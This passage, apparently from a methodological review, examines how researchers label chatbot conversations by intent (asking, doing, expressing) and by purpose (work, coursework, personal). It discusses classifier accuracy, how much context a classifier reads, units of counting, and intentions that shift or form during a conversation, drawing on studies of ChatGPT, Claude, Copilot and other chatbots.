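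Researchers who reuse the prompt have the same problem. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) applies it almost word for word to Australian messages from WildChat, and keeps the negative definition of Expressing. *WildSEEK* also has a category for messages with no clear instruction or question, such as greetings, statements and incomplete text, but calls it "No Request", which readers are unlikely to mistake for a measure of emotional life.

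### Donated conversations from four countries

Unlike OpenAI's researchers, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) could read what was in the Expressing category. For *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan*, they recruited 1,252 people through Clickworker, a site that offers small paid jobs online. Participants exported their entire ChatGPT history, and a script on their own devices removed names and contact details before they uploaded it. They also gave their age and gender. The dataset contains 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026, 44% of them from India.

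The participants are not typical of their countries. About two-thirds are men, and the median age ranges from 24 in Pakistan to 32 in Brazil. All of them do paid work online, many are students, and all were willing to share their conversation histories for money. People with very private conversations may have been less willing, which would make expressive use look rarer than it is. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella present their figures as describing this group, not national populations.

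They labelled the conversations with GPT-5-mini and OpenAI's prompt, but redefined Expressing as sharing emotions, statements or reflections, and added a category, Other, for whatever was left. The model labelled each user message using the previous five turns as context, and the most common label became the label for the conversation. If two labels tied, the conversation counted partly towards each.

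Asking remained the largest category in every country, though its share declined slowly. Doing stayed roughly flat except in Nigeria, where it rose. Expressing grew from a few percent of conversations to roughly a fifth or more in each country.

To test the labels, one of the two researchers read a random sample of about 50 conversations per country without seeing the model's answers. Dropping ambiguous cases left 194 conversations. The model and the researcher agreed on 81% of these, with a kappa of 0.55. Agreement was highest in Brazil (0.72) and lowest in Nigeria (0.44). The Asking and Doing labels were reasonably reliable, but the Expressing labels were not. The model found most of the conversations that the researcher considered expressive (recall 0.78), but the researcher rejected about two in three of the model's Expressing labels (precision 0.35), usually because the conversation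 was Asking or Doing.

These two figures are based on very few conversations. With 81% accuracy, the model made about 37 errors. Even if all of them involved Expressing, the researcher could have placed at most about 22 of the 194 conversations in that category. The true precision could therefore be noticeably higher or lower than 0.35. In addition, only one person decided the correct labels.

One of the two also read 100 conversations from each country that the model had labeled Expressing, including ChatGPT's replies. Purely emotional expression was rare. Nearly all the conversations included a request for information, advice or a task, and the request was about the personal material. A user in India described a long-distance relationship at length, then asked whether the age gap was acceptable in India. A user in Nigeria had paid a large sum to an online seller who had gone silent, and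 wanted to know what to do. Neither question could get a specific answer without the story. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella attribute the low precision to this mixture of disclosure and request.

Their new definition probably contributed too. Under OpenAI's wording, a message that includes a request can't be Expressing. The new definition covers sharing emotions, statements or reflections, so the question about the age gap fits both Expressing and Asking, but the classifier can return only one label. The model tended to label such messages by the disclosure and the researcher by the request, though they may have understood the conversation in the same way.

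### What grew when Expressing grew

The rise in Expressing happened within individual users' histories and isn't explained by the arrival of chattier new users. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared the first three active months of 449 users with their last three, which were typically 20 months apart. On average, a user's Expressing share rose by 13.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 12.0 to 15.3), while Asking fell by 10.6 points and Doing by 3.0. Expressing rose for 81% of users. People who joined in different years also changed in parallel.

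The comparison doesn't settle what those people started doing. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella treat the Expressing share as an upper bound because of the low precision. If the error rates in their test held for the whole collection, a reported share of 20% would mean a true share of about 9%.

The trend needs the same caution as the level. Suppose someone asks in 2023 what a medicine does. In 2025 she lists her symptoms, says she is frightened, and asks the same question about a new prescription. She is still seeking information, but the classifier may now label the conversation Expressing. The change in how she writes would then appear in the figures as a rise in Expressing and a fall in Asking, the same pattern that a real move away from questions would produce. The test also yields only one precision figure for the whole period, so it can't show whether this mislabelling became more common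 as people disclosed more.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella offer two explanations for the growth. Users may have learned that more context gets them better answers, or newer models may draw out more disclosure because they are more conversational. Either would explain why people who want something from ChatGPT tell it more about themselves, and the 400 conversations that one researcher read suggest that most users did still want something.

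OpenAI's global figures also show Expressing growing, from just under 8% to 13.8% in a year, under a definition that should exclude any message with a request. Messages that ask for nothing may well have become more common. But a simple "thanks" counts towards the figure just as a confession does, so the increase doesn't confirm that emotional use is growing.

### Three categories, with one label or several

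Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used the platforms' categories despite knowing they were crude. A taxonomy has to be broad to stay stable across hundreds of millions of conversations. The only descriptions of use on that scale rely on these categories, so researchers who invent better ones cannot compare their results with those descriptions. Broad categories are also easier to apply, and OpenAI's annotators agreed more often on asking, doing and expressing than on topics or work activities.

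A broad category hides the specific uses within it. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella therefore also clustered each country's conversations separately. In Pakistan, for example, the largest cluster was translation between Urdu and English. They recommend that companies publish both the category and cluster results. Clustering by topic doesn't solve the problem with Expressing, however, because a conversation about a frightening prescription is about health whether or not the user is asking anything.

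A scheme could keep its categories broad without forcing a choice between them. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) gives each prompt separate yes-or-no labels. One records whether the user gives an order with an imperative verb, as in "Write me an essay". Another covers orders that name the act of asking, as in "I ask you to write an essay", and another covers questions that seek information. "Can you write an essay?" works as a request for a task, so it doesn't count as seeking information. If a message contains both an order and an information-seeking question, an annotator can answer yes to both.

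A less drastic option is to rank the labels. *AURA* (2025), a study of chatbots that conduct surveys, used a language model to label each of the chatbot's questions with a primary intent and any secondary ones. About 65% of the questions had more than one intent, such as thanking the respondent and then asking for detail. People checked only 20 of the labels. Survey questions written by a chatbot may also combine functions more often than users' messages do. Ranking keeps some of the original difficulty, since the model still has to label either the fear or the question as primary.

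The choice affects a trend. Suppose that, out of 100 conversations in each of two years, the same number include a question, but more of the questions come with personal disclosure in the second year.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 80 | 60 |
| Disclosure and question | 10 | 30 |
| Disclosure only | 10 | 10 |
| **One label, disclosure takes priority** | 80% Asking, 20% Expressing | 60% Asking, 40% Expressing |
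| **One label, question takes priority** | 90% Asking, 10% Expressing | 90% Asking, 10% Expressing |
| **Separate yes-or-no labels** | 90% ask, 20% disclose | 90% ask, 40% disclose |

If disclosure takes priority, Expressing doubles and people appear to ask fewer questions. If the question takes priority, nothing seems to have changed. Separate labels are needed to see that people asked as often as before but disclosed more while asking.

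Separate labels take more work because each one needs its own test against human readers, and "discloses something personal" is hard to define. The extra work seems worthwhile for Expressing, since most of the confusion in the four-country study came from messages that did two things at once. Separate labels would not distinguish the student from the developer who each asked for a function that reverses a list, because they typed the same words and any label based on those words will be the same for both.

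## Work, study and personal life

Chatbot companies use another set of labels to classify use as work or non-work, or as work, coursework or personal life. They do this to record whether a request for code comes from a student studying or a developer at work.

### One essay request under two schemes

OpenAI gives a single message a yes-or-no label based on whether it seems related to "doing some work/employment". Anthropic sorts whole conversations into three categories. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella describe these as Work, for tasks related to the user's profession; Coursework, for coursework or academic help; and Personal, for anything else.

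*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) explains why Anthropic separates study from other uses. Use at work affects the labour market most directly, while educational use may show where future workers are learning to work with AI.

OpenAI's topic prompt includes the example message "Write a three-paragraph essay about Abraham Lincoln." The next table lists various people who could send it and the correct label for each under the two schemes.

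| Who sends the message | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A pupil with homework due | Not work | Coursework |
| A teacher who needs a model answer for a class | Work | Work |
| A writer with a contract for a study guide | Work | Work |
| A tourist who has just visited Lincoln's birthplace | Not work | Personal |

OpenAI's scheme puts the pupil and the tourist in the same category, while Anthropic's separates them. A classifier that has only the message will give all four people the same label under either scheme.

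OpenAI's topic labels don't isolate schoolwork either. The topic prompt lists the Lincoln essay under generating arguments or summaries, and "How do black holes work?" under tutoring or teaching. In the sample that Chatterji and colleagues studied, tutoring or teaching made up 10.2% of messages. That figure presumably includes messages from curious adults and omits those from pupils who had ChatGPT write an essay for them.

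Anthropic also matches conversations to occupations, but being a student isn't an occupation, so help with coursework mostly goes under "Educational Instruction and Library", alongside the preparation of teaching materials. Appel and colleagues report that this group grew from 9% of Claude conversations in January 2025 to 15% in November. Someone who saw only the group's name might think more teachers were using Claude.

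### How the shares have changed

Chatterji and colleagues estimate that 53% of ChatGPT messages were unrelated to work in June 2024 and 73% in June 2025. Daily work messages more than tripled over that year, from 213 million to 716 million, but non-work messages grew eightfold.

New users explain only part of the rise in ChatGPT's non-work use. Each new group of sign-ups has used ChatGPT less for work than earlier groups did, but the non-work share has also risen within each group. Among people who had joined by mid-2024, that share changed in nearly the same way as it did among all users. It rose in every age group.

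Employers may also have contributed to the rise in the non-work share. The sample excludes company accounts, so if a firm buys ChatGPT Enterprise and its staff stop using their own accounts at work, their work messages leave the sample. The non-work share then rises even though nobody has changed what they use AI for. The study can't show how often this happened.

In its March report, Anthropic says that between one week in November 2025 and one in February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. The February share for work is what remains after subtracting the other two. The last column shows what the shares would have been if coursework had fallen and work and personal use had kept their proportions to each other.

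| | November 2025 | February 2026 | February, if only coursework had fallen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 46% | 46% | 50% |
| Coursework | 19% | 12% | 12% |
| Personal | 35% | 42% | 38% |

Under a yes-or-no scheme like OpenAI's, nothing would seem to have changed, since 54% of conversations were non-work in both weeks.

Anthropic attributes some of the drop in coursework to winter breaks in some countries during the February week. It also reports that rising sign-ups from about February brought in more casual users. The holidays can't be the whole explanation, because on their own they would have raised personal use to about 38% and also raised the share for work.

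Newcomers could plausibly explain the rest of the rise. In the February data, 38% of conversations were personal among people who had signed up a year earlier, compared with 44% among the newest users. But that gap is fairly small, so newcomers would need to account for a large part of the traffic to produce the remaining rise by themselves. Anthropic also found that coding was moving from the Claude website to its API, which developers use to build Claude into other software. This would remove work conversations from the website's figures, much as an Enterprise contract removes them from OpenAI's.

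People who had used Claude for at least six months were 7 percentage points more likely to use it for work than newer users. This could be because people find more uses for Claude at work as they get to know it, but Anthropic notes that early adopters may be different people, such as programmers, and that the data leave out anyone who gave up on Claude. OpenAI tracked the same groups of users over time and found that ChatGPT use became less work-related.

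Appel and colleagues tested their new classifiers against one researcher's judgement on a small set of conversations from users who had given permission for someone to read them by sending feedback. They kept the classifiers that were "directionally accurate" and advise against treating any of the measures as exact. The seven-point changes are probably more reliable than the levels, as long as the classifier made the same kinds of mistakes in both weeks. But an influx of casual users, who may write differently, could have changed those mistakes.

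OpenAI says the balance between work and non-work use on consumer ChatGPT accounts "continued in line with past trends" in the first quarter of 2026. The non-work share had been rising, so this probably means it rose further, but it could also mean that the balance held steady. The analysis leaves out OpenAI's coding product, Codex, which OpenAI thinks is probably drawing technical work away from ChatGPT.

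### Facts that are missing from the transcript

A classifier could not label the Lincoln essay correctly without information about who the user is and what will happen to the essay. For other requests, the correct label depends on who pays the user, or on plans the user has not settled yet.

The message "explain photosynthesis in simple terms" is for work if a teacher sends it while preparing a biology lesson. It would be coursework if one of her pupils sent it, and probably personal if a gardener did. The teacher wants a simple way to explain something she already understands, but a pupil might also ask for simple terms. A father could also send the message while helping his daughter with her homework. That would be academic help, though he isn't studying anything himself, and the brief definition of Coursework doesn't specify whose studies count.

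Knowing that a user teaches biology would help to interpret a request about photosynthesis, because explaining photosynthesis is a recognisable part of the job. Most work messages are less distinctive. In a report on work use, OpenAI examined a random sample of work-related messages that people in the United States had sent from individual accounts. It classified 61.5% as generic, meaning they concerned tasks common to many occupations, such as writing emails or scheduling meetings. Another 21.8% concerned tasks associated with the user's own occupation, and 16.8% concerned those associated with somebody else's.

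A café owner who asks about a clause in her lease is doing the kind of task a solicitor does, but for her own business. A classifier given her occupation might wrongly label the question as unrelated to her work.

A user's occupation doesn't reliably show whether a message is for work. In Chatterji and colleagues' sample of users with known occupations, 57% of messages from people in computer-related jobs were for work, compared with 50% in management and business and 40% in non-professional jobs. Someone who guessed from occupation alone that a programmer's message was for work would therefore be wrong more than four times in ten. These users may not be typical, and all three figures are well above the 27% for ChatGPT as a whole in June 2025.

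An unpaid carer looking after his mother, who has dementia, asks for a spreadsheet to track her medicines, appointments, expenses and hours of care. The coordinator of a care agency could ask for exactly the same thing. Chatterji and colleagues describe their label as a measure of paid work, which would exclude the son. But their prompt refers only to "doing some work/employment", without mentioning pay, and most people would agree that looking after someone with dementia is work. If the local council began paying him for those hours, the spreadsheet would become part of a job without any change to the request.

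Economists call this kind of unpaid work household production, and Chatterji and colleagues think AI could affect it at least as much as it affects paid work. The non-work share combines unpaid work, such as the carer's spreadsheet, with limericks and questions about football scores, so it is not a measure of leisure.

A job seeker's request for a better CV is clearly related to employment, but writing a CV isn't the same as doing a job. Under OpenAI's wording, the request could count as work or not. Anthropic's definition fits an accountant applying for another accounting post better than a school-leaver who has no profession yet. A careers adviser improving a client's CV is clearly working, though her message might be identical to the client's.

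This affects how to interpret the four-country study, whose participants all do small paid jobs online. Drafting CVs, applying for jobs and preparing for interviews were among the most common activities in the conversations its classifier labelled Work. An economist who used the share of Work conversations to estimate how much AI helps people do their jobs would therefore include people who are looking for work and may not have a job.

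A message about employment may not be part of the user's job. OpenAI gives "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of a work message. Classifying it as work is a good guess if the user works in human resources and has to pass the complaint on. But the user could also be an employee complaining about her own manager, in which case she is trying to get something from her employer, perhaps with a union's help and in her own time, rather than carrying out a task for it.

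A shop assistant learning Python asks how loops work because she might retrain as a data analyst. Her question would be coursework if she had enrolled on an evening course, work if her manager wanted her to automate the stock list, and personal if she just liked puzzles. She has no course and no instructions from her manager, and she hasn't decided whether to change careers, so her purpose is hard to classify. Finding out whether she later becomes an analyst won't help, since a purpose is what someone wants at the time. Asking her might not help either, because she may not know how serious she is.

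The subject of a conversation helps somewhat in cases like these. Appel and colleagues examined a large cluster of Claude conversations about developing and debugging software, 64% of which Claude had labelled as work. That is well above the average of 46%, but more than a third were still labelled as coursework or personal use. In a cluster about managing personal life and everyday tasks, Claude labelled 17% as work. Some of those users may have been assistants managing someone else's schedule, and some of the labels may have been wrong.

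### Personal messages in office language

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also applied Anthropic's three categories to their donated ChatGPT histories. Personal use made up more than half of the conversations in every country:

| Country | Personal share | Kappa between model and researcher |
|---|---|---|
| India | 61.5% | 0.90 |
| Nigeria | 55.0% | 0.76 |
| Brazil | 63.7% | 0.79 |
| Pakistan | 55.4% | 0.84 |

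Across the four countries, work and coursework each accounted for about a fifth of conversations. In India the work share was 18.5%, which Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compare with OpenAI's global figure of 27%. They attribute the gap to their sample being younger and having a larger share of students. The figures also come from different questions. OpenAI's applies to a single message and allows two answers, while Anthropic's applies to a conversation and allows three. A trainee nurse's revision might count as work-related under OpenAI's question and as coursework under Anthropic's.

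The comparison with Claude is closer because the categories are the same. Work made up 46% of Claude conversations in November 2025 but about 21% of these donated ones. Different definitions can't explain much of that gap, so it probably mostly reflects who uses each product and what they use it for.

The model and one of the researchers chose the same label for 88% of the 194 conversations that were also used to test the Expressing label. The kappa was 0.82, compared with 0.55 for asking, doing and expressing. Coursework was especially easy to recognise, probably because exam questions and assignments look like coursework. These figures may slightly overstate how well the classifier works, since the researchers had dropped the ambiguous conversations, which might well have included cases like an unpaid carer's spreadsheet.

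The model made about 23 errors, and in 15 of them it labelled a personal conversation as work. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella attribute this to personal queries that borrow professional language. For example, a tenant who wants her deposit back may write to her landlord in the style of a company's legal department so that she is taken seriously. A request to make such a letter more formal adds even more office language to the text the model classifies.

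Even if all of the other mistakes, about eight, had removed conversations from the work category, the model would still have counted about seven too many, or between three and four percent of the 194 conversations. This overcount is substantial because work makes up only a fifth of all use, and kappa does not measure it. The true figure is uncertain because the test was small and the researcher also had to judge the purpose by reading the conversation.

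### How much a workplace account settles

Apart from the text of a conversation, the company that runs a chatbot already knows the user's account type, which is a clue to their purpose. If an employer pays for the chatbot and the user logs in with a work address, most of the messages are probably for work.

*AI in the Enterprise* estimates that 82% to 89% of the use of Microsoft's Copilot for organisations is for work and about 10% is personal. A company that skipped the classifier and counted everything on these accounts as work would be wrong about one time in ten. That error might be acceptable in a total, but it would hide all the personal use.

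The account can also change the best guess about a particular message. Suppose that "make this paragraph more formal" is twice as common among work messages as among other messages. On consumer ChatGPT, where about 27% of messages are for work, the chance that this one is for work would be:

(0.27 × 2) / (0.27 × 2 + 0.73 × 1) ≈ 0.43

On a workplace account where 85% of messages are for work, the same calculation gives:

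(0.85 × 2) / (0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 1) ≈ 0.92

For the same words, the best guess is "not work" on the consumer account and "work" on the workplace account. The factor of two is invented, and the starting shares come from classifiers that relied on the text. If Copilot's classifier also misclassifies letters to landlords as business correspondence, the true share of personal use on workplace accounts is higher than 10%.

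Only a little over 2% of prompts were for informal exchange or entertainment. This is weak evidence that people use this Copilot for work, although Microsoft's researchers also treat it as confirmation. They estimate that personal use is several times as common as that, so most personal use presumably consists of ordinary requests to find information or edit text, such as an employee asking Copilot to improve a letter to her child's school.

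The study also excludes accounts at educational institutions, which would reveal less about a user's purpose. A university may give the same chatbot to lecturers, administrators and students, so a university-paid account doesn't show whether a request for an essay plan comes from someone setting the essay or someone who has to write it.

OpenAI's *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) links records from ChatGPT Enterprise accounts to workers' roles and to labels for the tasks in their messages. Knowing a user's role would help to distinguish a biology teacher from her pupil, or a careers adviser from her client. One of the study's samples covers more than 1,500 organisations and 17 million messages. The study finds that people use these accounts for many tasks, including writing, technical work and communication.

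According to the trade publication TechInformed, more than half of active users did some documentation or technical writing in a given week, and large shares used ChatGPT for legal, financial or tax tasks. People also have to do legal, financial and tax tasks for themselves. An accountant who uses her work account to ask about a tax deduction is probably asking for a client, especially given her role, but she could be filling in her own return.

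Accounts are harder to interpret when the paying customer is not the user. Appel and colleagues report that Claude labelled 74% of API traffic as work, compared with 46% on the Claude website. The paying customer on the API is often a business, but the person using its software may not be at work. If a tutoring company earns money by passing a pupil's algebra homework to Claude, the definition of purpose used here makes the request coursework, because the pupil is the user. The classifier may have trouble identifying the user as a pupil, since each record in Anthropic's API data contains only one prompt and one reply, with no link to earlier exchanges.

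## One message or the whole conversation

Earlier messages can explain a prompt such as "give me 10 more", but sometimes the useful message comes later. Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot for a three-paragraph essay about Abraham Lincoln. The request looks like a pupil's homework, but in her seventh message she types "now write a mark scheme for it". Pupils seldom need mark schemes, so this message makes it less likely that a pupil wrote the first one. A classifier can use the later message only if researchers include it in the input.

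### How much the classifier reads

The last column of the table shows whether a classifier labelling the teacher's first message would also have her seventh.

| Study and label | What the classifier reads | Does it have the mark scheme request? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues, most labels | One random message and up to ten earlier ones | No |
| *AI in the Enterprise*, user intent | One random prompt and three other user prompts | Possibly |
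| *AI in the Enterprise*, work activities | The whole conversation | Yes |
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, topic | The first five exchanges | No |
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, intent | Each user message with the five turns before it | No, but that request gets its own label |

The ten earlier messages that OpenAI gives the classifier seem to include ChatGPT's replies, so they probably cover about five exchanges. If OpenAI randomly samples the teacher's seventh message, the context will leave out her original request but include several revised essays, and the classifier will probably choose "work". If it samples her first message, there is no earlier context, and the classifier will probably choose "not work". A larger sample won't remove this error, because it recurs whenever OpenAI samples an opening message that only a later one explains.

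OpenAI's team gave only one classifier access to later messages. The classifier that rates the user's satisfaction also receives the next two messages, presumably because users react to a reply after reading it.

Microsoft's researchers say only that their three extra prompts come from the same conversation, so some may come after the prompt being classified. The user wrote all three, so the classifier doesn't see Copilot's replies. If Copilot offers a table or a chart and the user types "the second one", the classifier can't tell which the user chose.

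Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used only the first five exchanges for topics to limit the cost. This is reasonable if people say what they want early, but it misses any change of subject after the fifth exchange. They assigned the Asking, Doing and Expressing labels by a majority vote that includes later messages, but the earlier ones can outnumber them. If someone asks six questions about a symptom and then requests a letter to her doctor, the conversation counts as Asking, although she may have asked the questions to prepare for the letter.

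Often there is no further context to include. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a healthcare experiment that gave patients a chatbot, 81.5% of conversations consisted of one message and one reply. Patients asking about a treatment may write less than people drafting a document, but when a conversation is this short, the classifier gets nearly the same text under every rule.

### The chatbot's side of the conversation

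A classifier needs the chatbot's replies to understand a user message like "the second one". But replies tend to be much longer than the messages they answer, so a classifier that reads everything can give too little weight to the user's words. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* describes a field experiment on the chatbot Agnes AI in which users typed an average of about 1,100 characters each and the chatbot wrote about 4,100.

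The choice between reading one message and reading the whole conversation matters when the chatbot suggests a purpose the user hasn't mentioned. For example, a gardener asks why leaves change colour, and the chatbot explains and then offers to make a worksheet. A classifier that reads the whole conversation might take the word "worksheet" as evidence that the user is a teacher, although the gardener never mentioned a worksheet.

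The Agnes researchers labeled each session's starting intent using only the user's opening message. They had randomly assigned 9,586 new users to a warm, chatty version of the chatbot or a concise, neutral one, and they needed a label that neither version could have influenced.

Including the assistant's replies can add many labels to a conversation. Microsoft labeled user goals and Copilot's actions separately, and its classifier found an average of 1.68 work activities per conversation for users and 3.26 for Copilot. About two-thirds of a combined list would therefore have described what Copilot did.

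### Counting messages, conversations or people

The unit of analysis, which is whatever receives a single label, can change a percentage even when every label is correct. Suppose one person has a ten-message chat about a family holiday, and another sends three separate one-message requests for work. Work accounts for three of the four conversations but only three of the 13 messages.

| What the researcher counts | Personal | Work | Personal share |
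|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 10 | 3 | 77% |
| Messages, with at most six per user | 6 | 3 | 67% |
| Users | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Conversations | 1 | 3 | 25% |

All four shares are accurate. The first is the share of the exchange that was personal, and the last is the share of occasions that were personal. The six-message limit comes from one of OpenAI's smaller samples. Researchers can use such a limit to keep heavy users from dominating the results.

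Chatterji and colleagues present their main figures as shares of messages, but their sample has only one message per conversation. Sampling the four conversations above this way would pick the holiday chat a quarter of the time, however many messages it contained. To recover the 77%, the researchers would have to weight each sampled message by the number of messages in its conversation. They do weight by daily traffic, but that doesn't correct for conversation length.

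The estimate that 73% of messages were unrelated to work is closer to a share of conversations, unless it was adjusted for conversation length. Multiplying it by the total number of messages gives the right number of non-work messages only if work and non-work conversations are about equally long. If non-work conversations tend to be longer, the true number is higher.

A high message count doesn't always mean a purpose matters much to the user. Someone who has to ask for the same correction four times adds four messages because the replies were poor. The chatbot's manner can also raise the count. In the Agnes experiment, the warm version increased exchanges by 24.2% but sessions by only 8.1%.

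Counting conversations requires deciding where each one ends. At the time of the experiment, Agnes kept everything a user wrote in a single thread, so the researchers started a new session after any gap of 30 minutes. In their example, a user requests a product image for a coffee brand, returns 40 minutes later to discuss a personal problem, and after another 47 minutes asks a factual question about the Philippines. The 30-minute rule splits these into three sessions, while a 60-minute rule would combine them into one. The experiment's main results held under both rules, but a single label for the combined session would have to omit two of the user's purposes.

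A single purpose can also extend over several conversations. In *Conversations in Space*, Amin, Adatepe and colleagues (2026) studied eight people who used language models intensively at work. One of them copied individual paragraphs of a document into new chats, revised each one and put the document back together. Counting each conversation separately would record this work on one document as several uses. The new chats might also lack the message in which the user explained what the document was for.

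Researchers can avoid choosing one label for a mixed conversation. When Microsoft's classifier finds several work activities in a conversation, each counts as an equal share of it, so four activities count as a quarter each. *ShareChat* (2025), which introduces a dataset of chatbot conversations, has a model list the user's intentions in order, skipping greetings and thanks. In its example, a user asks how to reverse a list in Python and then what the weather is in Tokyo, and the model should return both. The list of intentions preserves the change of subject, but its entries are still close to the user's requests.

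### Students who declared their intention first

Researchers who read a transcript rarely know what the user had in mind before typing. In *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development*, Wittig, Mailach and colleagues (2026) had students state what they intended. Third-semester computer science students at two universities spent four months building a web application in teams with a GPT-4 chatbot. The researchers analysed the behaviour of 64 of the 93 students who started, after excluding those who had used the chatbot very little or far more than everyone else.

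Before each conversation, a student had to choose an intention from a list or write one. The list had seven options:

- generating code
- debugging
- generating tests
- understanding code
- working out requirements
- asking about a lecture
- asking about a programming language or framework

Students couldn't change their choice during a conversation. The researchers expected them to start a new one if their intention changed.

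The researchers randomly assigned the teams to three versions of the chatbot. The control group used an ordinary one. The second group's chatbot received the project task and the declared intention as extra instructions. The third group's chatbot suggested follow-up questions and better prompts. Two of the researchers then read 45 conversations from each group, spread across the project, and labeled each prompt with the intention that fit it best. They counted a prompt as mismatched if their label differed from the intention the student had declared.

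| Share of conversations | Control | Declared intention added | Suggestions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt out of line | 26.7% | 28.9% | 22.2% |
| At least one prompt out of line | 62.2% | 68.9% | 53.3% |
| More than half of prompts out of line | 35.6% | 37.8% | 26.7% |

In the control group, more than half of the prompts were out of line in 16 of the 45 conversations. With so few conversations, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 50%, and the range should be wider if some students contributed several conversations. The conversations averaged about three prompts, so "more than half" often means two out of three. The differences between the groups could easily be due to chance.

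Not all of these figures measure drift. In 12 of the control group's 45 conversations, the first prompt didn't match the intention the student had just declared. Wittig and colleagues suggest that inexperienced developers struggle to decide in advance what they want. Some students may also have clicked the nearest option to get past the menu, especially in the control group, where the choice didn't affect the replies. But mismatches were about as common in the group where it did, so carelessness is probably not the whole explanation. The two researchers could also have misread some of the prompts.

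The options on the menu were kinds of help, so they are closer to requests than to purposes. About a fifth of the prompts in "generating code" conversations were questions about the programming language. A student who asks for a login page and then asks what one of its lines does has changed her request, but she still wants a working login page. Wittig and colleagues analysed only conversations about the project, so all of these students presumably shared the further goal of finishing it. The study is good evidence that requests change within a few messages, but much weaker evidence that purposes do.

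The Agnes experiment seems to suggest the opposite. Its researchers sorted messages into performing tasks, socialising and exploring knowledge, then compared the label of each later session's opening message with the most common label in that session. The two matched in 93.8% of the 5,778 sessions where both were available. However, this test is more lenient because the opening message counts towards the most common label. A session with one message always matches, and a longer session can match even if almost half of its messages had other intents. An opening message can therefore be a good guide to the main kind of request but not to much of what the user did next.

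### Purposes that form on the way

People sometimes begin a conversation without knowing what they want. *DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson and receives one in a neutral, formal tone. It feels wrong, but she can't explain why, so she asks for "maybe a unique tone?" The chatbot asks what kind, and she doesn't know. The next draft is too emotional and the one after that too distant. She realises only after several more turns that she wants an essay that is emotionally restrained but still reveals something personal.

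Kim and colleagues turn this into a formal model. They write *I*ₜ for the set of requirements the user has formed by turn *t*, and assume that the set never shrinks:

*I*₀ ⊆ *I*₁ ⊆ … ⊆ *I*ₜ

The user starts with a few broad requirements, each of which can lead to more specific ones. Someone who wants a poem about an animal may realise, after seeing a draft about a dog, that she wants it to be about a pet, and later that the pet should be a cat. She discovers a new requirement when a reply asks about it directly or contains an example of it, and replies that come close can move her towards it. Until she discovers it, she can't ask for it, though she might say "maybe another type of pet?" without being able to name one.

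The theory explains why a clarifying question can fail even when the user cooperates. In a drawing task, simulated users discovered 45.6% of their intentions with a small Llama model, but only 40.0% when the researchers told the model to help them discover what they wanted. The model had mostly asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer. This is weak evidence about people, because the researchers had built the simulated users to be unable to answer those questions. In a separate test with 75 people, participants were more satisfied and finished sooner with a model trained by the team's method. That result is consistent with the theory but doesn't show that participants' intentions formed as it describes.

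Most of these requirements concern the output, so the essay's purpose may not have changed. But a purpose can form in the same way. Someone could request the essay out of curiosity, be pleased with the fourth draft, and then decide to enter it in a competition. The purpose of the first message was still curiosity, even though the user now plans to enter the competition.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real users may abandon intentions or form them entirely during the conversation. Amin and colleagues found that some people abandoned lines of work while trying alternatives. One said, "My chat looks like a graveyard of half-finished ideas", and couldn't tell which approach was current. A classifier that processes such a chat from beginning to end should not treat the last idea as the aim of all the earlier ones.

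The Agnes researchers measured how mixed a user's intents were. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the shares of a user's exchanges that fall into the three categories, the measure, called intent entropy, is:

entropy = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + *p*₃ ln *p*₃) / ln 3

A category with no exchanges adds zero to the score. The score is 0 if all the exchanges have the same intent and 1 if they divide equally among the three categories. A session with eight task exchanges and two social ones scores about 0.46, whether the social exchanges come together at the end or separately in the middle. To capture the order, the researchers also calculated how often an intent continued from one exchange to the next. Eight of the nine steps keep the same intent if the social exchanges come together at the end, but only five do if they come separately in the middle. A single label for the whole session would be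 "task" in both cases.

The researchers had assigned the two versions of the chatbot at random, so they could test whether its manner affects what users go on to ask for. The warm version raised average entropy by 5.8%. In the first session, entropy rose by 9.2% among people whose first message was social, but showed no clear change among people who began with a task. The mixture of requests in a transcript is therefore partly an effect of the chatbot. The researchers avoided dividing up users' first sessions by their most common label because the chatbot could already have influenced it.

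### When more context misleads

A classifier that reads the whole essay conversation might conclude that the user wanted a restrained but revealing essay. She did want that by the end, but she had no such idea when she began. Reading more of a conversation gives a classifier more material for an account in which every message leads towards the last one.

A later message is good evidence about an earlier purpose only if the purpose stayed the same. The person who asked for a mark scheme was probably a teacher from the start, because someone's job is unlikely to change during a seven-message conversation. But a pupil who wanted an essay to hand in might have become curious about how a teacher would mark it. In that case, a classifier that relabelled the first message as work would replace a correct label with a wrong one.

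Earlier messages can also mislead the model. For example, a user might spend nine messages on an invoice and then ask whether ice reduces pimples. OpenAI's prompt has the model classify the last message "based on the context of the previous messages", but doesn't cover changes of subject. The model could therefore label the question about pimples as work-related, even though it would have labelled it correctly without the earlier messages.

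One safeguard is to limit what a classifier may infer. *Directional AI Advice* told its model to give a patient's message a second label only if the patient explicitly raised a second topic, not if the first topic merely implied one. A patient who asks about the side effects of a medicine may also be wondering whether to take it, but the model shouldn't add a label for that. The labels therefore omit some concerns that patients have but don't mention.

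Labeling a message like "give me 10 more" requires context, even though context can encourage a tidy story. Because of that risk, researchers should decide which moment a label describes. If it describes what a user wanted when she sent a message, the natural context is the earlier messages and the replies to them, and later ones should be used more cautiously. If it describes what the conversation ended up being useful for, a classifier needs the whole conversation. Researchers could also label a sample of opening messages twice, with and without the rest of the conversation, and publish how many labels change. This would show how much the figures depend on later messages, but not which of the two labels was right.

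## Fiction and role-play

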